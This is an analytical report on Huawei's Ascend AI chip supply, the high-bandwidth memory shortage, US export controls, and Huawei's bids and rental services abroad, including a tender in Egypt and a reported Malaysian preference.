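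The memory shortage got worse in the autumn. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). That is nearly the price of a B300, whereas Epoch AI had assumed it would be half.

In November, the technology news site The Information reported that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM (cited in Stan, 2026). Huawei reportedly told customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would largely use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which neither company may sell to China.

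Smugglers evade the ban by attaching the memory to nearly worthless processors, because US rules classify such a package by its processor. Workshops in China then melt the solder to remove the memory, often damaging it. A Shenzhen broker put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000. The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no figures for how much memory is smuggled, but it is consistent with the price rises.

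The US rule of November 2026, which restricts Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad, has probably increased demand for Ascend chips in China. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips but have not decided how much, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report.

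Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may shift up to half of its budget for buying and renting them to domestic suppliers. Fifteen billion yuan would buy 60,000 of Huawei's 950DTs at the September price. Huawei won't get all of that money, since Tencent also backs the chipmaker Enflame, but it is likely to remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chips, and ByteDance will split its spending among its own chips, Huawei's and those of Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer.

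These rivals also need factories and memory. Since the rule, TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, which will probably push more of them towards SMIC. Epoch AI had already assumed that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM would fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers expanded.

Huawei is unlikely to have spare chips, even though Chinese cloud companies are expected to slow their total AI spending and Alibaba has said it may lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity. The companies are losing access to Nvidia hardware at the same time, and AsiaOne cites people familiar with their plans who say domestic production cannot keep pace with demand.

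### What scarcity implies for exports

Xu's remarks mostly support McGuire's argument that China will keep its scarce chips at home. According to ServerNews, Xu said that Huawei is prioritizing Chinese customers and has no plans for now to expand overseas, but that it does supply a limited number of customers abroad. ServerNews does not name them.

Huawei has held chips back from customers before. In 2025 it offered 200,000 910Cs for sale and kept about 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects, according to Gulf News. At the time, a shortage was sending buyers to Cambricon. If Huawei can set aside a third of its best chips, it could set aside 1% for foreign governments, especially if Beijing asked it to. The Straits Times reported in September 2026 that Huawei was exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt.

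Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Exporting 1% of them, or 15,000 chips, would be enough to supply several governments with a national AI system. That is five times the number in the whole Malaysian plan and would fill 39 of Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix systems. The loss to US suppliers would still be tiny, because those chips would have the computing power of about 8,800 H100s, or 0.04% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship that year. Even if Huawei exported every chip it made, it would replace less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia is expected to ship.

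The 950PR is the easiest chip for Huawei to spare for export because it doesn't use up HBM. Chips with HBM are harder to export because a foreign ministry is unlikely to sign a contract that requires it to obtain smuggled memory.

Beijing has also had more to lose from exporting Ascend chips since November. AsiaOne reports that Z.AI, a Chinese AI developer, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model since the new US rule, and that Moonshot, another, has warned that its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. Such companies could use the Ascend chips that Huawei sells abroad. The rule may therefore leave more foreign buyers looking for an alternative to Nvidia while giving Huawei more reason to keep its chips in China.

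The supply shortage that limits Huawei's exports could end by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it would still make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. But in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would equal 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s, roughly 14 to 20 times what Epoch AI estimates for 2026. Huawei could then export on a large scale unless Chinese demand had grown just as fast.

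## Offers, bids and deployments abroad from July 2025 to December 2026

Huawei has made a formal bid to the Egyptian government, and it is not publicly known to have got further with any foreign buyer since May 2025. It may have done so, since Eric Xu has said that Huawei supplies a few customers abroad, who remain unnamed. The table lists the known cases by date, and its last column shows how far each one got on the scale from a sales pitch to a repeat order.

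| Case | Chips | US alternative | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, July 2025 | 910B, low thousands | Nvidia and AMD in the Gulf, Nvidia in Thailand | Sales pitch |
| Latin America, June 2026 | 950 line, no quantity | US suppliers already active there | Under study, not yet a pitch |
| South Korea, planned for late 2026 | Ascend chips, no quantity | Nvidia-based systems | Planned launch |
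| Egypt, August 2026 | 1,408 of the 950 line, plus 600 of the 950 line or 910B | Possible offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft | Formal bid |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | 910C, no quantity | US chips, which have needed a licence since November | Reported preference |
| Huawei Cloud's overseas service, November 2026 | 950 line, for rent | US cloud companies | On sale, no named customer |

### The small offers of 2025

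In July 2025, two months after the US guidance on Ascend chips, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Thailand. According to the report, which Advisor Perspectives republished, Huawei was offering a few thousand of its older 910Bs and keeping the better 910C for Chinese companies that could not get the best American chips. Foreign customers could use 910Cs only remotely, through a CloudMatrix 384 system in China.

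None of this had led to a final deal. Potential buyers in the UAE, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, showed no interest, and the state of the Thai talks was unclear. Saudi Arabia was the best prospect, and one of Bloomberg's sources described talks with the Saudi Data & AI Authority as advanced. But the kingdom also had reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, and a state-backed Saudi AI fund had said it would divest from China if the US asked.

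Huawei's offers to the UAE and Saudi Arabia come close to a test of the warning about the company. At the time, the two countries had just agreed to buy well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, but the US Commerce Department had not yet approved the shipments. Neither country is known to have accepted Huawei's offer.

That result is only modest evidence against the warning. A few thousand 910Bs could not have replaced a million Nvidia chips, and the US guidance made the Huawei chips legally risky to use. The wait was also short, because Washington authorised chip exports to one company in each country that November. Nobody knows what the Saudis would have done if they had gone two years without a licence, or if Huawei had offered them 100,000 chips.

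US officials drew opposite conclusions from the offers at the time. Supporters of the Gulf deals wanted to approve them quickly, before Huawei could sign up customers and later sell them more. Others thought the US could take its time and insist on security conditions, because the offers were small and the chips were not Huawei's best. More than a year later, Huawei still had no completed deal abroad, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026).

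### Plans for Latin America and South Korea

In June 2026, Mark Chen, who runs Huawei Cloud in Latin America, said the company was studying whether to use Ascend 950 chips in its cloud and AI services in the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). He gave no timeline and said the 950 line was still in the early stages of deployment in China.

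Mark Chen was talking about Huawei's own cloud, though Stan describes this as a study of whether to sell the chips in Latin America. Huawei would keep the hardware and rent out computing time. If the chips were in Brazil or Mexico, customers could keep their data nearby without buying an Ascend server. Brazilian interest may have grown since November, when Brazil joined the countries that need a US licence for advanced American chips.

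South Korea was supposed to get Ascend chips sooner. Chen (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*, reported in July that Huawei was preparing its first AI chip launch there for the fourth quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether the launch has taken place, and the quarter ends on 31 December.

A launch in South Korea would show only that Huawei was offering the chips for sale. South Korea is a US ally whose companies can buy Nvidia chips far more easily than Gulf buyers can, so a Korean order for Ascend chips would more likely reflect price or Nvidia's waiting times than US export controls. Huawei would also have to explain to Korean customers where its memory comes from, since South Korean manufacturers are not allowed to sell it any.

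### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Egypt is the only known case of Huawei answering a government tender with a quantity and a schedule. Bloomberg reported the bid on 26 August 2026, citing documents and people familiar with the matter. Other accounts, including Business Today Egypt's *Huawei pitches Egypt on AI data center with advanced chips* (2026), rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently.

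Huawei proposed a cloud for Egypt with 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips to train AI models, according to the fullest account of the offer, *"هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Two inference clusters would use another 600 chips, either from the same series or 910Bs. Huawei planned to build it all in 12 months.

Huawei was now offering its best chip, which Stan identifies as the 950DT. A year earlier, it had refused to export the 910C. The bid therefore weakens the argument that scarcity will keep the best Ascend chips in China, but only for showcase-scale deployments.

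The proposed uses included military, surveillance and other government work. Huawei bid with iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that the US put on its Entity List in 2019. Their 102-page proposal included technology that uses a national population database to recognise vehicles and people, and a platform that shows a whole city on one screen. Huawei was offering the state a complete system, with the chips as one component. Nvidia sells nothing quite comparable, so Egypt could prefer Huawei's bid even if it considered Nvidia's chips better.

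When the Trump administration learned of the bid, the State Department contacted Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a group to make a rival offer. Al-Eqtisadiah says this may be the first time the US and China have competed directly for the same government tender for an AI data centre. It is unclear whether the American side ever submitted a bid. In early September, theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, said the US counter-offer had not gone beyond outreach to the three companies.

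The US offer could also come with conditions on how Egypt used the chips, because exports of AI chips to Egypt have required US approval since 2023. It was unclear whether the US would forbid uses such as surveillance, or whether American officials had reminded Egyptian officials that using Ascend chips could break US law.

### Whether Nvidia won the Egyptian tender

Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September, and Egypt and China agreed to expand their cooperation on AI. On 8 September, three companies signed an agreement for a large Egyptian data centre business that would use Nvidia chips. In *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, Lee (2026) describes these events as a contest that the US won.

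The Nvidia deal was probably a separate project. Vodafone Business, the African technology company Cassava and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric agreed to set up their own venture, Africa Data Centers Egypt. The communications ministry witnessed the signing, but Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* describes no government purchase and does not mention Huawei's tender. Vodafone and Cassava plan to rent out computing power from Nvidia chips, whereas Huawei had offered to build systems for the government's own use.

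The companies and the timing also suggest that these are two separate projects. Microsoft and AMD, which the State Department had approached, have no announced part in the venture. The signing came 13 days after Bloomberg's report, which is very little time to set up a venture of that size from scratch.

The widely quoted figures of $1 billion and 200 megawatts are long-term targets for the completed project. Egypt's communications ministry expects $200 million of foreign investment at first and 20 megawatts of capacity over three years.

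Lee also mentions that Egypt's communications minister met a US consortium of data centre developers after Xi left. The meeting seems to have been about another separate project. Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre* says the chairman of Heka Data led the delegation. In November the US company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced another AI data centre, worth $750 million, in Egypt's new capital, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt's New Capital* (2026).

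At the end of August, Egypt had not confirmed whether it had accepted Huawei's bid or awarded the tender, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei bids to supply Egypt with 2,008 AI chips*. No award or rejection appears to have been made public since. The Nvidia-based venture might reduce the need for a government system, because ministries could rent capacity from it. It could also make no difference, since a military that wants its own surveillance system may not want to share a facility with Vodafone's customers.

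If Huawei won, it would be hard to say whether a US supplier had lost a sale. American AI companies had not traditionally treated Egypt as a target market, and the State Department started looking for a US offer only because Huawei had made one. But the Vodafone deal suggests that Egyptian buyers can get Nvidia chips, at least for commercial use. If the Egyptian government still chose Huawei, it would probably be for the company's surveillance software, its price or closer relations with Beijing.

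### Malaysia's sovereign AI programme

In September 2026, the Malaysian government was reportedly leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a sovereign AI programme worth 2 billion ringgit, or roughly $500 million. This would be a government purchase, unlike the private Skyvast project of May 2025. It is unclear whether the government has decided since. A reported preference is weaker evidence of demand than a signed contract, but stronger than a sales pitch because it comes from the buyer's side.

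Malaysia's programme could be much larger than Egypt's. If a quarter of the budget went on processors at $20,000 each, the price Skyvast's budget seemed to imply, it would buy about 6,000 chips, three times as many as Huawei offered Egypt. The real number could be very different, because neither the government's hardware budget nor Huawei's price is public.

The 910C is a plausible choice for Huawei because it is no longer the company's best processor. Malaysia takes on more risk, because the US guidance names the 910C and could deter the government's contractors and banks.

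Malaysia's statements in November 2026 about new US chip rules concerned access to American chips, so they are not evidence that the government had chosen or rejected Ascend. The new licence requirement could still affect that decision. A Malaysian contract with Huawei after the US refused a licence would be the clearest support yet for the warning.

A preference that already existed in September would be harder to attribute to the November rule. But Malaysian officials could have anticipated the rule. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had drafted a licence requirement for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. If the officials expected trouble getting Nvidia chips, they would have had a reason to consider Huawei well before the rule took effect.

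### Renting Ascend chips from abroad

On 30 November 2026 Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 computing service to customers outside China, two months after launching it at home. According to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), Huawei says the system can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. If true, this would address a known weakness of Ascend chips.

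TechNode names no customers and does not say where the chips are. They are probably in China, as they were when Huawei offered foreigners remote access to CloudMatrix in 2025. In mid-November, Huawei and several other Chinese companies also opened a 950DT cluster for foreign users in the southern Chinese port of Shantou. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the cluster cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million) and stands beside a landing station for undersea cables. At Huawei's September price of more than 250,000 yuan per card, the whole budget would have bought fewer than 4,000 cards.

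The Shantou operators call their business "token export". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token. A user abroad sends a request to China, a model there processes it, and the answer goes back by cable. Invest in China's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* says that by April 2026, before the new cluster opened, people in parts of Southeast Asia had begun using AI services run from Shantou.

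Shanghai's Lingang district is pursuing the same business. Yicai Global's *Shanghai FTZ's Lingang Special Area to Become Global Hub for Token Services* cites projects for customers in Cambodia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and in Europe and the US. Neither account identifies the chips, so these customers are evidence of foreign demand for Chinese AI services, but not necessarily for Ascend.

Renting out chips lets Huawei avoid several of the problems with selling hardware. The chips can stay in China, and foreign customers don't have to install servers or find engineers who know Huawei's software. Renting also eases the conflict between exports and Chinese demand, because Huawei can give a rented chip in Shantou to a Chinese customer when the contract ends, which it can't do with a chip sold to a customer in Cairo.

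Renting Ascend chips still carries legal risk, because General Prohibition 10 covers use as well as purchase, and a foreign company that trains a model on a rented Ascend cluster is arguably using the chips. A company that only buys tokens is at less risk, because the prohibition depends on knowledge and the company may not know which chips produced the tokens. US officials would also have more trouble finding such a customer than a data centre full of Huawei servers.

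Renting chips in China is a poor fit for sovereign AI, though, because the data would leave the country. The service would suit a games studio or software company that wants cheap computing power, but those customers can often rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company instead. Huawei could solve the data problem by putting chips in its data centres abroad, as it was considering in Latin America, but then it would have to export them.

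Token customers are also hard to count as lost sales for Nvidia. When someone in Jakarta uses a Chinese model because it is cheap, the company that runs the model chooses the chip. Nvidia loses some business if that company would otherwise have served the request from Nvidia chips in Malaysia, but the customer never made a decision about Huawei.

### How big the Egyptian bid is

At Huawei's September price in China of about $37,000 per card, 2,008 of the 950DTs it offered Egypt would cost about $75 million. That is 0.6% of the $12 billion Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026.

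The order would take a similarly small share of Huawei's output. The 2,008 chips would be 0.3% of the about 700,000 that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026, or 0.13% of Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that 320,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips would be 950DTs, including those with smuggled memory, and Egypt would take 0.6% of these. ServerNews reports that the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, 80 times the Egyptian order.

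The sales that Washington has approved in the Gulf are also far larger. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to two state-backed AI companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The limit was the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, apparently for each company. In the table, each GB300 counts as one B300, the chip it is built around. All 2,008 of Huawei's chips are assumed to be 950DTs, the most favourable case for Huawei.

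| Measure | The Egyptian bid equals | 35,000 B300s equal | 950DTs needed to match 35,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed at 4-bit | About 300 B300s | 118 times the bid | About 236,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | About 1,000 B300s | 35 times the bid | 70,000 |

The first row matters more for training, and its result agrees with Al-Eqtisadiah's estimate that the bid was worth a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. The second row matters more for generating answers, where Huawei's chips compare better. Both rows are based on specifications, which probably flatter Huawei's chips.

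The authorisations are upper limits and do not show how many chips G42 and Humain have received. To match the arithmetic speed of the 35,000 Nvidia chips authorised for one company, Huawei would need about three-quarters of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. To match both companies' chips, it would need about 470,000 950DTs, nearly 50% more than it is expected to make.
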